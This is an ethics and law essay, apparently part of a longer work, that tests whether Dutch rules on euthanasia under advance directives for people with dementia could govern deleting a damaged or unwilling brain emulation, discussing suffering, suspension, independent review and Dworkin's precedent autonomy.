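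An emulation might stop recognising its children and simply greet them as pleasant strangers. Vrij Nederland's *Weet een dementiepatient nog wat ze bedoelt* (2019) describes a woman who could end up the same way. Jet, a retired speech therapist, wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she no longer recognised her children or grandchildren. She laughed a lot while discussing this and said that she was fine where she lived. If she were still laughing after she stopped recognising them, the condition in her directive would be met, but a physician could not point to any suffering.

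Palliaweb's *Casus wilsbekwaamheid/wilsonbekwaamheid* (2021), a Dutch teaching case, mentions 27 patients with advanced dementia whose euthanasia requests physicians turned down because of difficulties over unbearable suffering. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees also check the physician's reasoning. In one dementia case, they found it insufficiently clear how the physician had established that the patient's suffering was unbearable at the time of death.

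Some of the signs of suffering that the committees accept are questionable. Pijnakker studied 14 of their judgments from 2012 to 2020 and found that the accepted signs included loss of dignity and decorum, seen against the patient's life history. Such signs may show what the person who wrote the directive would have felt about the situation, but not what the patient feels now. A fastidious man might be horrified by the idea of incontinence but no longer mind it once it happens. Visible anger, fear and grief are better evidence of what the patient feels.

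### Looking for suffering in an emulation

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford, raised many of the questions about suffering emulations in a 2014 paper, *Ethics of brain emulations*. One of them, according to the publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), is when it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive" an emulation. Sandberg did not expect an easy proof that software can suffer. BioEdge reports that he advised presuming that an emulation may have the same kind of mental life as the brain it copies, and treating it accordingly.

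On that assumption, weeping and sleeplessness are much the same evidence of suffering in an emulation as in a patient. An operator could also observe the emulation around the clock and examine activity in the modelled brain regions involved in pain and fear. That activity would need careful interpretation because the damage might have altered those regions.

The absence of visible distress is hard to interpret in an emulation. The man in judgment 2019-79 revealed his suffering by wandering and lashing out. An emulation that communicates only by text can do neither, so its calm replies would not show that it was content. The operator would have to give it another means of expression, such as a simulated body, before drawing conclusions from its behaviour.

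In situation B, the emulation has lost an ability and says "not now". Neither fact shows that it is suffering, so the Dutch suffering requirement is not met unless longer observation reveals lasting distress.

### Why a request without suffering has no force

The suffering requirement comes from the conflict between the duty to protect life and the duty to relieve suffering, which courts recognised before the Euthanasia Act. Physicians who stood trial relied on the defence of necessity in article 40 of the Criminal Code. Pijnakker explains that they had to follow the weightier duty, and that the patient's self-determination counted only in the context of suffering.

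In *Schoonheim* (1984), the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that suffering can include the fear of further decline or of no longer being able to die with dignity. It ruled in *Chabot* (1994) that the cause of the suffering may be psychiatric, and in *Brongersma* (2002) that there must be a medical cause. According to the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, the law therefore does not cover people who consider their lives complete but have no condition that causes them great suffering.

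If a patient is not suffering, the physician has no duty to relieve suffering that could conflict with the duty to protect life, and the patient's request alone cannot create that conflict. Under the Dutch rules, a clause that requires deletion on a fixed date, or when the operator breaches a contract, therefore fails. The second trigger in the example clause, being put to work the original person would have refused, fails for the same reason.

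Critics of the Dutch rules might reply that people should be free to end their lives without convincing a doctor that they are suffering. But that argument supports letting the person who will die decide, and in situation A that person is the emulation, which wants to go on existing.

The emulation in situation A might nevertheless hate its work so much that its life is miserable. Unwelcome work is not a medical condition, although it could cause one, such as depression. More importantly, the operator could stop assigning the work, and so could hardly claim that deletion was the only way to spare the emulation.

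### What an operator could try first

Sandberg discussed several other options in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. People could stop an emulation or restore it from a backup. They could also give emulated animals virtual painkillers, or leave out the systems that produce pain. Sandberg thought flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of", and was unsure whether scientists could store them while trying to make a better version. According to the 2014 paper, as quoted by MercatorNet, if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a human in the same condition, it is wrong to do so to the emulation. Sandberg warned that this could leave many emulation "patients" in need of support.

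| Option | What it could achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the emulation's circumstances | It ends distress caused by work, isolation or confusing surroundings. | It does not help if the cause lies in the emulation itself. |
| Relieving pain or distress | It makes life bearable while the damage remains. | It may dull the emulation or change its character. |
| Repair | It brings back a lost ability, perhaps including decisional capacity. | Engineers may not know how to do it, and trying it out on copies creates more emulations that could suffer. |
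| Suspension | It stops all suffering at once. | It also stops everything good, for as long as it lasts. |
| Restoring an earlier copy | It produces a healthy running emulation. | It may replace the damaged emulation without helping it. |

A physician treating dementia has far fewer options. Judgment 2019-79 of the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees describes a man with dementia for whom a specialist suggested stronger tranquillisers, talks with a spiritual counsellor and a better daily routine. His existing medication already made him groggy, and he fell regularly. The committee agreed that stronger tranquillisers were not a reasonable alternative, and that a counsellor would probably have had no effect at such an advanced stage.

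The committees also infer from the diagnosis that there is no prospect of improvement, because dementia has no cure. An operator has no comparable diagnosis to rely on, so it would have to find out what was wrong with the emulation and show that nobody could fix it. It could also save the emulation's state, try a treatment for a day and restore the saved state if the treatment made things worse, which a physician cannot do with a patient.

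Even so, the operator would not have to try every alternative to deletion. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees accept that for a patient "enough is enough" at some point, and an emulation that has been through twenty distressing repairs could reach that point too. If the original explained why certain treatments would be unacceptable, the operator would also have a reason not to insist on them.

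### Whether suspension is relief or an evasion

Suspension would relieve an emulation more completely than any drug relieves a patient. Its nearest medical equivalent is palliative sedation, in which a physician lowers a dying patient's consciousness until death. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees do not count palliative sedation as a reasonable alternative that a patient must accept before receiving euthanasia. An original might similarly refuse suspension in advance. But physicians offer palliative sedation only to patients expected to die within about two weeks, and it cannot give them a healthy life afterwards, whereas a suspended emulation might have one if somebody finds a way to repair it.

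The committees' rule on reversible coma could give an operator better support for deletion. If a physician has used drugs to put a patient into a coma, and the patient had already asked for euthanasia, the physician may perform it without waking the patient, provided the suffering would probably return on waking. The committees consider it inhumane to wake someone just to confirm that they are still suffering. By analogy, an operator might delete a suspended emulation without restarting it.

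The analogy is sound for proof of suffering, since nobody should restart an emulation in agony just to check. But the operator would still need to show that there was no reasonable alternative to deletion. A suspended emulation does not deteriorate or suffer, so deletion gives it no further relief and could prevent only the suffering that would follow a restart.

Several philosophers have defended pausing a life as an alternative to ending it. Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, consider cooling terminally ill patients to a very low temperature before they die, in the hope that future doctors can revive and cure them. They argue that euthanasia aims to end suffering, with death only a side effect, so ending the suffering without permanent death would be better. Andrade and Redondo (2024), in *Is Cryocide an Ethically Feasible Alternative to Euthanasia?*, also defend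 preserving patients who consent. Buben (2023), in *Dying to Live*, accepts preservation as a last resort for people whose brains are deteriorating and whom medicine cannot yet help.

Revival is the weakest part of Minerva and Sandberg's case, since they put the odds of cryonics working very low. Suspending an emulation does not have this problem, because the operator can restart it from the same point. But Minerva and Sandberg mostly have in mind patients who choose to be preserved. The emulation in situation B cannot make that choice, and its clause asked for deletion.

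If nobody ever restarts a suspended emulation, it will have no more experiences than a deleted one. An operator might choose suspension because it removes the problem as deletion would, without anyone having to take responsibility for a death. Suspension is a real alternative only if somebody has the task and the means to look for a repair and restart the emulation when one is available. The committees want an alternative to work within a reasonable time because a patient in pain needs relief soon. The search for a repair could take a long time, but a suspended emulation would not experience the wait.

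Suspension leaves room to correct a mistake, even without a plan to repair the emulation. The risk is that someone later restarts the emulation without knowing or caring that it would be in agony. Buben notes that cryonics patients depend on the company staying in business and topping up the liquid nitrogen. For an emulation, the company's failure might be less dangerous than a successor that takes over the stored copy and runs it. If the suffering was extreme and nobody could secure the copy, this would be a serious reason to prefer deletion.

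### Whether restoring an earlier copy ends the present emulation

Live Science quotes Sandberg as saying that emulations can have "partial deaths" that do not seem as bad as ordinary ones. In the example, an accident destroys an emulation and somebody restores it from a backup, but it loses the memories formed since the backup was made. How bad such a death is would depend on the age of the backup.

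Whether restoration helps the damaged emulation depends on whether the restored emulation is the same person, which is disputed. Hayworth ties identity mainly to memories, so on that view it may be the same person with a gap in its memory. On Cerullo and Wiley's view, restoration brings back somebody else, and overwriting the damaged emulation kills it.

An operator can avoid choosing between these views by suspending the damaged emulation, starting the earlier copy and keeping both. Suspension alone stops the damaged emulation's suffering, but the operator could consult the earlier copy about what to do next.

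The clause also requires the operator to erase the backup, even if it is healthy. The damaged emulation's suffering might justify ending that emulation, but it is no reason to erase a backup that would not suffer if someone started it.

An emulation that was damaged from the start has no healthy earlier copy, and running the scan again with better software would only produce a new emulation.

Restoring an emulation to an earlier state does not undo its past suffering. The forum post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* imagines kidnappers who torture a man and then return his mind and body to exactly their earlier state. Its author is fairly sure that this is still wrong. An operator that let an emulation suffer every day and restored it every night would erase its memory of the suffering but continue to cause it.

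### When repair would change who the emulation is

Suppose a damaged emulation remembers having children and misses them terribly, but cannot recognise them. Engineers could end its distress by repairing its ability to recognise faces, which would make it more like the original person. They could also end the distress by removing its attachment to the children, but the original person might have valued that attachment more than comfort.

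An alternative has to be reasonable from the patient's point of view, and some people would reject the second repair. The man in judgment 2019-79 asked for euthanasia if "my character changes or I become a different person". For someone like him, removing the attachment would cause what the directive was meant to prevent. But the damaged emulation may no longer share this concern, and it is the one in distress. If a milder treatment would help, such as a reversible reduction in anxiety, the operator should try that first.

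Repair might also erase all of the emulation's memories and character. Minerva and Sandberg discuss a similar outcome for revived patients. They accept that a total loss of identity would resemble death for the preserved person, but still think revival with amnesia would be better than ordinary death, partly because the new person might resemble the old one. That is some comfort to people who care about leaving a successor, but it does not help the suffering emulation if the repair ends its existence. Such a repair should therefore not count as an alternative to deletion.

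An emulation could therefore meet the Dutch requirements if it were in severe and lasting distress, and nobody could relieve that distress or repair the emulation without replacing it. The operator would also have to show that suspension offered no realistic hope of a later repair, or that the stored copy could not be protected from being restarted in agony.

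## Who may carry out the deletion, and how

Even if an emulation met all of these requirements, nobody following the Dutch rules would have to delete it. A Dutch physician may refuse for any reason, as den Hartogh points out, because the Act contains only an exception to a prohibition. The 2020 rulings settled when a physician may treat a directive as a request, but they did not remove the freedom to refuse. The committees still use the word "may" in their guidance.

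According to the current Code of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, a physician who does not want to perform euthanasia should tell the patient as early as possible, so that the patient can approach someone else. Relatives can raise the subject, as the husband did in 2016, and explain what the patient meant, but neither they nor a nursing home can make a physician perform euthanasia.

### How often physicians use the permission

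In 2025 the committees received 499 reports of euthanasia for dementia. According to RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the patient could still decide about it in 492 of them, leaving seven (1.4%) in which the patient no longer could. The committees judged eleven such cases that year, four of which had arrived in 2024. Coers, Ronde and colleagues report in *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026) that the yearly number has varied between two and eleven since 2015.

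A year earlier, members of the liberal party VVD remarked in written questions published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that six cases in 2024 seemed few next to the large number of people with a directive. Some of those people will have asked for euthanasia in person while they still could, and others will have been refused. The committees do not count refusals, but their chair, Mariëtte Moussault, writes in the RTE report that refusals of euthanasia in general may outnumber the cases in which it goes ahead.

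Physicians are much less willing than the public to accept euthanasia for people with late-stage dementia. *Euthanasia in Dementia*, a review of Dutch and Belgian practice, reports that 60% of the Dutch public considers these patients eligible, but only 24% of general practitioners, 23% of clinical specialists and 8% of elderly-care physicians in nursing homes find euthanasia acceptable for them. The nursing home physicians, who know these patients best, may be more reluctant because they have seen many of them settle in, or because they are thinking of who would have to give the injection. The answers also depend on the question. *Euthanasia requests in dementia cases* reports that in 2012, between 29% and 33% of physicians could at least conceive of granting a request in advanced dementia.

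Many physicians hesitate because they cannot talk with the patient. *Opinions about euthanasia and advanced dementia* draws on interviews with 51 physicians and 16 members of the public. The physicians wanted a conversation to check both the request and the suffering, although the law lets a directive replace the request. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia*, De Boer, Coers and colleagues (2025) put eleven statements to thirty medical, ethical and legal experts, who agreed on seven. According to Coers and colleagues' summary, the experts held that present behaviour and expressions should override a directive even after the patient has lost capacity, which goes further than the Supreme Court did.

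Coers and colleagues also studied 14 real cases in which physicians considered acting on a directive, seven of which ended in euthanasia. Only two of those seven patients had lost capacity entirely. The physicians kept asking themselves whether they were sure, and a case manager slept about an hour the night before one euthanasia, wondering what would happen if the patient said no. Many of the physicians had more experience with euthanasia than is usual, so the average Dutch physician is probably even more hesitant.

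Physicians also face pressure in the other direction. In an older survey cited in *Euthanasia requests in dementia cases*, 29% had felt pressure from the patient and 34% from the family. After a motion in parliament, the government asked for new research on why euthanasia has become more common. The Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport sent the resulting study, *Het RISE-onderzoek* by van Wijngaarden, van Thiel and colleagues (2026), to parliament on 2 July 2026. Dagelijkse Standaard's *Artsen ervaren druk door toenemende normalisering van euthanasie* (2026) reports the study's main finding on pressure, which is that more people see euthanasia as a normal way to die and find it harder to accept a refusal. The researchers think this could make physicians more reluctant. Their study covers all euthanasia, so it does not show how much pressure comes from families holding a directive.

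That kind of pressure does occur. Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, whose physicians often take on requests that others find too difficult, runs a telephone line for colleagues. Its *2025 in beeld* describes a call from a nursing home physician whose patient had dementia. The patient's children were pressing for euthanasia because she had a directive and had never wanted to live like this, but the physician saw no present suffering.

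### A clause in the hands of a company or an heir

The children in that example could only press. With a pre-scan deletion clause, the person pressing might also control the server.

By deleting an emulation, an operator could save money or get rid of a customer with a grievance against the operator. An heir could gain if the original person had set money aside to keep the emulation running. Dutch relatives may also inherit when a patient dies, but their financial interest can do less harm because they do not make the decision about euthanasia.

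A contract could make things worse by turning the clause into a duty. If the original gave the heir a right to enforce it, an operator that kept a frightened emulation running would owe the heir damages, and its engineers would have a financial reason not to examine the emulation's condition closely. Dutch law has no comparable duty. Van Cauter (2026) objects to the proposed Belgian extension on similar grounds, arguing in *Wie de euthanasie-arts elke beoordeling van het lijden ontneemt* that a physician who may no longer judge the suffering becomes an executioner. An engineer who must delete on instruction would be in the same position.

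Permission alone also has a weakness, because an operator that profits from an emulation's work could refuse forever to delete it, however much it suffered. A Dutch patient whose physician refuses can turn to another physician. In judgment 2025-034, described by RTE, the nursing home physician would not perform euthanasia on patients who had lost capacity, so a relative turned to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, and one of its physicians took the case. That organisation's physicians performed euthanasia in 180 of the 499 dementia cases in 2025. An emulation exists only on its operator's machines, so no outsider can take over its care without access to them. Somebody outside the company should therefore have both the permission to delete an emulation and the access needed to do it.

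### Who would take the physician's place

The Act relies first on the physician's own conviction. In judgment 2025-034 the physician visited the patient six times in two months, read the care notes and spoke with staff and family before deciding. A psychiatrist could do most of this for an emulation, with an engineer to explain the damage.

The operator's own engineer would know the system best but depends on the operator for a salary. Nursing home physicians are often employees too, but they answer to disciplinary boards for their medical decisions, as the 2016 case showed, and can refuse an employer who wants them to end a patient's life. Engineers who run emulations would need a similar professional body before anyone could rely on their judgment in the same way.

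The physician must also give the drugs in person. According to the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, no relative, nurse or colleague may do it instead, and the physician may not leave the drugs with the patient beforehand, in case somebody uses them while the physician is away. Of the seven cases in 2025 that failed the committees' review, two failed because the physician had not personally given all the drugs.

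For an emulation, this would mean that only the person who judged the case could give the command to delete it. This would rule out automatic deletion. An operator could easily write a program that shows the emulation photographs of its children every month and erases it after it fails three times to recognize them. The program would carry out the clause exactly as written, but nobody would have considered whether the emulation was suffering or what its objections meant.

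### The two independent physicians

In advanced dementia, the physician normally consults two colleagues, one who gives the formal second opinion and one who is an expert on the disease. Neither may be a relative or friend of the patient or take part in the treatment. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie prefer the first to be chosen from a duty rota, so that the physician cannot pick someone likely to agree. The treating physician should stay out of the room during the consultation. In one 2025 case, the committees found a breach because the physician had sat in.

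A second opinion can change the outcome. One physician told Coers and colleagues that she had been drawn into the perspective of the patient's spouse until a consultation "held up a mirror", and she then decided not to proceed. But a physician may still go ahead after a negative opinion if the reasons are good enough. NRC reported that the health inspectorate and a disciplinary board criticised a physician in August 2020 for failing to justify doing so in the case of a 67-year-old patient with dementia.

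A psychiatrist could assess an emulation's capacity and suffering. The second expert would have to say whether anyone could repair the damage. Independent candidates for that role would be scarce at first, because the field is small and some of its members have a financial stake. Privacy would also be difficult, because the operator controls the hardware and could read everything the emulation hears and says during a confidential interview. The assessors would need to run the emulation on a machine outside the operator's control and keep track of the copy left behind.

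It would also be safer to require both experts to agree. Dutch law can leave the final decision to the physician because the physician normally gains nothing from the death, but an operator would often gain from the deletion.

### Reporting and review

Dutch review depends on physicians reporting their own cases. They have a strong reason to report, because they lose their exemption from punishment if they don't. The pathologist can also examine the body, and there is usually a family who knows what happened.

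A deletion leaves no body, and the evidence consists of logs on the operator's servers, which the operator could erase along with the emulation. If the emulation had no contact with the original's family, perhaps nobody outside the company would know it had existed. A duty to report afterwards would be easy to evade, so the operator should have to report the planned deletion first and deposit the records with someone else.

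The euthanasia review committees (RTE) review cases of patients who have lost capacity more thoroughly than most. They always discuss these cases at a meeting, send the draft judgment to the members of all five committees and publish the result. The committee assesses whether the physician could reasonably have been convinced about the request, the suffering and the alternatives, but does not decide the case afresh. A negative judgment comes too late to help the patient, but it may protect later patients, because physicians read the published cases and know that a committee will examine their own.

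That protection would be weaker for emulations. An operator might carry out a deletion clause only once, and a company that is closing down has little reason to fear a judgment against it. The reason to act first and review later is weaker too. The committees took 37 days on average to reach a judgment in 2025, and a patient in unbearable distress would suffer through such a wait if the review came first. An operator could suspend an emulation so that it doesn't suffer during the wait, and a committee could review the case before the deletion becomes irreversible.

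Prior review also has drawbacks. Whoever gives the command may feel less responsible once a committee has approved the deletion. The committee might also see only a file prepared by people who want it. The committee would therefore need the power to restart the emulation and speak to it, and someone should be assigned to argue for keeping it. The committee would need an engineer as well as the kinds of members who sit on a Dutch committee.

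### The criminal courts

Criminal courts play only a small part in the Dutch system. According to the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, prosecutors can investigate even a case that a committee has approved, if they hear of it from someone else. But they rarely bring charges, and judges are supposed to show restraint about medical decisions.

Courts can exercise this restraint because physicians, consultants and a committee have already examined the case. Physicians also have reason to follow the earlier steps, since ignoring them means losing the exemption from punishment. No criminal law yet protects an emulation's life, so an operator that skipped every safeguard would face no comparable penalty. A legislature would have to make deleting an emulation a crime before an exemption could encourage anyone to report it. If courts copied the Dutch restraint before then, the emulation would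 have almost no protection.

### Stopping the mind before erasing it

Euthanasia by injection uses two drugs. The first puts the patient into a coma. The physician checks that the patient no longer reacts, for example by touching the eyelashes or pressing hard on a fingernail, before giving the second drug, a muscle relaxant that stops the breathing. If the first drug has not worked properly when the second is given, the patient may be conscious and suffocating but unable to move or make a sound.

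To prevent this, the RTE introduced a rule on 1 July 2025. If thirty minutes or more pass between the coma drug and the final dose of muscle relaxant, the RTE judges the procedure careless unless the physician has restarted the whole procedure with a new coma drug through a new drip.

A badly planned deletion could cause something similar. If an operator disconnected the emulation's voice and simulated body, then erased its files one by one while the mind was still running, the emulation could experience its own destruction with no way to show it. The operator should first stop the whole emulation, then check that no copy is running anywhere, and only then begin erasing files.

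Suspending the emulation at that point serves the same purpose as the coma-inducing drug and hides nothing from anyone. It is more troubling if the operator suspends the emulation before it knows about the deletion, because this resembles putting the sedative in the patient's coffee.

### Hidden sedation

Both disciplinary boards faulted the physician in the 2016 case for not trying to tell the patient about the euthanasia, and the regional board also objected that she had not mentioned the sedative. Even an attempt that seems pointless may show that the patient understands more than everyone assumed. The criminal courts nevertheless accepted sedation as a precaution against unpredictable behaviour.

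The committees changed their Code in November 2020. NRC reported that physicians no longer had to discuss the time and manner of euthanasia with a patient who could not understand these subjects, and that they could give a sleeping drug if they expected aggression or agitation. In the Tweede Kamer, the minister described the rulings as a clarification of the law. Roelof Bisschop of the SGP, a conservative Protestant party, replied that the committees had broadened their interpretation of the law in the Code without prior political debate.

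The 2026 Code of the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie places more conditions on the physician than the news reports suggested. The physician must try to communicate meaningfully with the patient about when and how the euthanasia will happen, including any sedative. The physician may leave the subject alone only if raising it would harm the patient, for instance by causing severe agitation, or if it turns out that the patient cannot grasp it. The physician therefore has to find out what this particular patient understands, and cannot rely on a diagnosis of dementia alone. A sedative is justified only if there are signs that the patient may become restless, agitated or aggressive during the procedure.

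Physicians in the study by Coers and colleagues defended hidden sedation as the more humane choice. One thought it more responsible to put the drug in a patient's coffee than to restrain him and inject it. Another used hidden sedation but disliked it. The physicians also lacked guidance on the dose, and one team had to improvise after asking a pharmacy and several colleagues. In another case, a physician had agreed with the family to stop at once if the patient resisted. That is a good rule, but a sedated patient is much less likely to resist.

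A general practitioner quoted anonymously by NRC objects that acting on directives in this way takes away the patient's chance to go back on the wish. Such a patient can no longer withdraw the directive under Dutch law, but their behaviour still counts as evidence, which a sedative cuts off just before death. If a physician has watched a patient for weeks and knows how she reacts to being alive, the patient's reaction to a stranger with a needle adds little. But if nobody has observed her properly, the sedative may suppress the only objection anyone would have noticed.

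### When suspension protects and when it conceals

Some of the reasons for sedating a patient do not apply to an emulation. Nobody has to restrain an emulation or insert a drip, and it cannot hurt a nurse. The main humane reason to suspend it before deletion is to spare it the fear of being deleted.

An operator might also worry that the emulation would interfere with the deletion, perhaps by sending a copy of itself somewhere safe. An emulation that can plan such an escape very likely understands that it is about to be deleted, so the operator should treat an attempt as a reason to test its capacity again. The operator should not suspend it merely to get the deletion done.

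Whether suspension conceals anything depends mainly on what others have already learned from the emulation.

| What has happened before the suspension | Protection or concealment? |
|---|---|
| The emulation can decide for itself, and nobody has told it about the planned deletion. | Concealment. It could refuse, and its refusal would withdraw the clause. |
| The emulation is damaged, and only the operator has observed it. | Concealment, even if the operator means well. Nobody independent knows how it behaves or what it objects to. |
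| Independent assessors have observed the damaged emulation for weeks and recorded its objections. Any mention of deletion makes it panic. | Protection. The assessors already have the evidence, and another conversation would only frighten it. |
| The emulation is in agony, and the operator stops it at once and calls in a committee. | Protection, as long as the committee can have it restarted. |
| The operator suspended it over an unpaid bill and invokes the clause a year later. | Concealment, unless somebody independent first wakes it and asks. |

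The Dutch rule on drug-induced coma does not help the operator with the unpaid bill, because it covers only patients who had already asked for euthanasia and would probably suffer again on waking. An emulation that was well when the operator stopped it has made no such request, and waking it would not be cruel. If it was in agony when stopped, the assessors could start with its records, or try to relieve the pain before waking it.

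In situation A, an operator may never use suspension to avoid hearing a refusal. In situation B, it could suspend the emulation without warning once the independent assessors had finished their work. The assessors should confirm in writing that they heard the emulation's objections while it was awake. An operator that had to stop the emulation earlier, in an emergency, should not decide whether it is woken again.

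## Moral arguments for letting the earlier decision prevail

The Dutch rules would never permit deletion in situation A, and would permit it in situation B only if the emulation were suffering unbearably and nothing else would help. A person who signs a deletion clause may find this too cautious. They thought hard about their own future, and Dutch law on when physicians are exempt from punishment does not settle whether other people have a moral duty to do what they asked.

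### Dworkin's argument

The best-known defence of the earlier decision comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who gave the full version in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape a whole life around their own character and convictions, which he calls the integrity view. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he rejects a common alternative, that we should respect people's choices because they usually know best what is good for them. His reason is that people are also free to make choices that they themselves think bad for them. A smoker may wish to quit and smoke anyway, and a patient may turn down treatment so that somebody else can have it.

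The two answers lead to opposite conclusions about directives. If choices matter because people know their own interests, an old directive carries little weight, since people are poor judges of what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced. On the integrity view, deciding what should happen after one loses competence is part of shaping one's life. Dworkin calls the right to do so precedent autonomy. This right holds even if the patient now wants the opposite, provided the patient did not change their mind while still competent. He admits the consequences are "austere". On his view, carers who override an earlier directive to give a dementia patient life-prolonging treatment that the patient now pleads for violate that patient's autonomy, though their reasons may be humane.

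*Life's Dominion* also distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Agnieszka Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, illustrates this with a sailor who loves his wooden boat. His enjoyment of sailing is an experiential interest, which ends when he can no longer enjoy it. His interest in the boat's survival is a critical interest, meaning an interest in what he values becoming or remaining a reality, and other people can still serve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thinks a person's critical interests remain their most important ones even when they can no longer understand them. On his view, a patient who once thought dementia degrading still has an interest in avoiding it, although it no longer bothers them.

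In situation B, the original might have signed because being a parent was central to their life, and existing without any memory of their children would spoil that life as a whole. On Dworkin's view, the original's interest in avoiding this would remain even if the damaged emulation were content or said "not now". The argument applies even if the emulation isn't suffering, so it supports more than Dutch law allows.

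But Dworkin attaches conditions that situation B may not meet. The later party must have lost the general ability to run a life according to its own values, which Dworkin distinguishes from the ability to understand a particular subject. An emulation that cannot follow a discussion of its own deletion might still keep up friendships and make fairly consistent choices, and then it would keep its right to decide. The original must also have made an actual decision about the present circumstances, and it is not enough that deletion would suit the original's character.

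Dworkin's examples in the 1986 essay also concern people who refuse life-prolonging treatment. The nearest equivalent for an emulation would be suspension, not deletion.

The most doubtful condition is that the earlier and later parties be the same person. Dworkin believed that identity survives the most serious dementia, and accepted that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not. Anyone who uses his argument to justify deletion must therefore show that the emulation is the same person as the one who was scanned.

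Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock offer a way to avoid this problem in some cases. According to the Stanford entry, they think that someone whose mind decays until no person is left keeps "something like a property right" over the successor, much as people have some say over their own corpse. Jaworska calls it controversial to extend such a right to conscious beings. The right would also not apply in situation B if, as seems likely, the damaged emulation is still a person.

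### Replies on behalf of the present patient

Much of the debate concerns Margo, the cheerful woman in Pattinson's example who kept painting the same picture. If she had refused in advance any treatment for a life-threatening illness and then developed one, Dworkin would follow the directive.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would not let Margo's earlier wishes prevail. She replies, in the Stanford entry's summary, that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that Margo's earlier wishes went unfulfilled, but nobody can now improve the life she had before. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives and take part in them. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) adds that people with dementia are people with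 disabilities, whom others have moral and legal duties to protect.

Dworkin can answer with the example of the sailor's boat, since looking after the boat satisfies a past interest in the present. The example shows that there is some reason to do what the earlier person wanted, but nobody has to die for a boat to be preserved, so it doesn't show that this reason outweighs somebody's life.

Under Dresser's approach, the decision in situation B depends on how deletion would affect the emulation that exists now, and the original's signature makes little difference. Deletion would not benefit a contented emulation, but it might be the kindest course for one in lasting distress that nobody can relieve, even without a clause.

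Jaworska accepts more of Dworkin's framework. She points out that his idea of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them, and that brain disease can destroy one without the other. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care about her family or helping others, but be too confused to work out how to act on those values. Jaworska thinks holding values is enough to give a patient's present interests authority, and that carers should supply the practical reasoning the patient has lost.

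In situation B, an operator could look for signs that the emulation still values something. "Not now" might not express any value. But if the emulation is upset when somebody treats a visitor unkindly, or keeps trying to finish a letter to a friend, it still cares about something beyond its own comfort. On Jaworska's view, its interest in going on would then prevail over the clause.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets an even lower threshold. As the Stanford entry presents her view, anyone who can still make choices, and so control their own experience, has a will that deserves protection. An emulation that says "not now" and means it would qualify. Defenders of Dworkin reply that expressing a value matters far more than expressing a preference. That seems right for a choice between desserts, but a preference for staying alive is not trivial just because whoever has it cannot explain it.

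Another objection, which Walsh (2020) raises against Dworkin, is that the signer is deciding about what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that a person cannot properly assess before going through it. Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, replies that the reasons for honouring many directives still hold. Becoming an emulation would be a much clearer example than dementia, because nobody has done it yet. Still, the objection mainly weakens the view that people know their own interests best, which Dworkin had already given up. On the integrity view, people may commit themselves without knowing how things will feel.

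### How long the later life lasts

Two of the arguments rely on the fact that a patient with dementia usually has a limited number of years left. Jeff McMahan sides with the earlier person when the patient has ceased to be a person, partly because the competent years are the longer and more substantial part of the life. Jaworska answers that senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, whereas the patient's survival is at stake.

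A damaged emulation could run for longer than the original lived, perhaps for two centuries. The earlier part of the life would then no longer be the longer part, which removes one of McMahan's reasons for giving the earlier person priority. Jaworska's answer would also be weaker, because two centuries of an existence that the original despised are more than an unfortunate last chapter. But the emulation would by then have a long history of its own, which is difficult to see as merely the end of the original's life. The case for the clause therefore seems strongest soon after the damage, and weaker the longer the emulation has lived with it.

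### Dworkin and the Dutch dispute

The prosecutors in the 2016 case asked whether a person of sound mind may protect themselves against their later, demented self. Dworkin argued that they may, and the Dutch rule that an incapacitated patient cannot revoke a directive resembles his principle of precedent autonomy. The District Court came closest to his reasoning when it held that letting such a patient withdraw a valid request would defeat the purpose of the Euthanasia Act.

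The resemblance has limits. The Supreme Court relied on the parliamentary record, so its ruling does not depend on Dworkin being right. Dutch law also requires present suffering and treats a patient's contentment as a reason to stop. Both rules protect the experiential interests that Dworkin ranks below critical ones, so a physician following them could not euthanize Margo.

Dutch critics of the ruling are closer to Dworkin's opponents. Vink thinks patients with advanced dementia can still express a will, a position much like Shiffrin's. The regional disciplinary board held that even a good directive cannot override behaviour that conflicts with it, a view closer to Dresser's. Den Hartogh defends the majority view with a general rule of civil law about who can change their legal position, and a lawyer could accept this defence without any theory of critical interests.

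### What people say in experiments

Carter (2022) argues in *Advance Directives* that whether to follow a directive depends on whose wishes are authentic, a question missed by the usual debate between respecting autonomy and doing what is best for the patient. Carter concludes that carers should overrule a directive in a significant range of cases. Experiments suggest that many non-philosophers also consider authenticity.

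Earp, Latham and Tobia argued for such experiments in 2020, reasoning that ordinary people have to make these decisions. In a 2023 study, Earp and colleagues described to participants a patient with dementia who lacked capacity and now wanted something other than what she had asked for in advance. Among participants who judged that she was still her "true self", meaning who she really was deep down, an overwhelming majority set her advance instructions aside.

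That study asked people only about somebody else. *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, by Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, compared such judgments with what people want for themselves. They recruited 1,506 Americans online, aged 18 to 51, and kept the 1,445 who passed the attention checks. Each participant thought about themselves, their best friend or a stranger called Robin.

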